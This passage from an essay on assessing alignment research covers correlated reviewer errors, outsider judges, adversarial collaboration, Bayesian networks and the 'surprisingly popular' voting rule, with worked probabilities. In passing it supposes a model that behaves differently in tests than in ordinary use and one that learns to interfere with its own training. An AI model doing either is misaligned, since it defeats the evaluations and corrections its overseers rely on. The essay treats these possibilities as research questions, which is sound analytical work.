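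Another step is to include outsiders who don't share the field's assumptions. Suppose that b is 0.1 and that every school endorses all papers with hidden flaws. Two endorsements then make a paper 54% likely to be sound, and a third school's endorsement adds almost nothing. Suppose the third judge is instead an outsider who endorses 60% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones. The outsider is a worse judge in general but is no more likely to miss hidden flaws than other flaws, so their endorsement raises the chance to 64%.

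Some evidence suggests that research communities overlook reasonable ideas. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), the researchers broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas. They trained one model to judge which ideas fit together and another to judge which combinations existing groups of authors were likely to produce. Using only papers from before 2025, they selected less than 1% of possible combinations. Combinations that appeared in 2025 papers turned up in this selection about 36 times as often as chance would predict. Favouring combinations that existing groups were unlikely to produce helped to find entirely new ones. The study covers ideas for research, so it is a guess that communities overlook objections in the same way.

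Reviewers who disagree can also design a test together, as in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. It helps to do this before the result is known. When NeurIPS committees disagreed in 2021 and their chairs saw the opposing reviews, only 7% of the chairs' replies said that the other committee had been right. A theorist and an empirical researcher who disagree about the probe could agree beforehand on which lies to test, what success rate would count and what each would conclude from it. If they cannot find a test that would change either one's mind, they at least learn that their disagreement is not about this experiment.

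A Bayesian network can show how much an endorsement depends on assumptions that the reviewers share. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each claim to the claims it affects, and each claim has a probability given the claims that point to it. Bowkis and colleagues note that engineers have proposed such networks for combining evidence that a system is safe.

Suppose that the probe paper is sound only if models have similar internal states in tests and in ordinary use (an 80% chance) and the rest of the argument is right (a 37.5% chance). Together these give the 30% of the running example. The schools all assume the first claim and judge only the second, which they endorse at the usual rates of 70% if it is right and 30% if it is wrong. Two endorsements raise the chance that the paper is sound to 61%, and four raise it to 76%, but no number of endorsements can raise it above 80%. If an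 experiment made the shared assumption 95% likely, the figure after two endorsements would rise from 61% to 73%, and the limit would rise to 95%. The network can therefore help researchers judge when to stop asking more reviewers and start testing an assumption.

It can include only assumptions that someone has written down. Bowkis and colleagues add that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do, and that the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

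### When rejection is surprisingly popular

Sometimes a few raters see a flaw that most of the panel misses. They would lose a majority vote, and asking raters how confident they are often doesn't help, because those who are wrong can be just as confident. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

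Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and it is correct.

Suppose 60% of a panel endorse the probe paper, but the panelists expected, on average, that 75% would. A majority vote would accept the paper, whereas the surprisingly popular rule would reject it because 40% voted against it and the panel expected only 25% to.

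A simple model shows why this can be right. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of raters endorse a sound paper of this kind and 60% endorse an unsound one, whose flaw only some of them notice. Before reading the paper, each rater thinks it has a four-in-seven chance of being sound. By Bayes' rule, those who endorse it raise that chance to two-thirds and expect 80% of the panel to endorse it. Those who reject it lower the chance to a quarter and expect 67.5% to endorse it. If the paper is unsound, 60% endorse it, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67.5%, or 75%. The actual 60% is below the predicted 75%, so the rule correctly rejects the paper.

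Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions, including general knowledge, artwork prices and whether skin lesions were malignant. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses people's predictions of each other's forecasts to identify experts who have no track record. Its method outperformed others on 500 yes-or-no problems. *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (2023) adapts the idea to peer review by scoring papers from reviewers' ratings and their predictions of each other's ratings.

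The rule would suit alignment research in one respect, because nobody has to know the right answer to apply it. But raters need a fair idea of how their colleagues think. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey wrongly thought most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. The rule would have favoured the sceptical answer, even though its surprising popularity came from researchers misjudging their colleagues, not from special knowledge. A rater who wanted a paper to pass could also dishonestly predict that few others would endorse it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by rewarding accurate predictions.

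The rule cannot help if nobody sees the flaw. In the same model, suppose that the probe paper is unsound but looks exactly like a sound paper to everyone on the panel. Then 90% endorse it, as they would a sound one. The endorsers still predict 80% endorsement and the others 67.5%, so the average prediction is about 79%. Actual endorsement is higher than that, so the rule accepts the paper.
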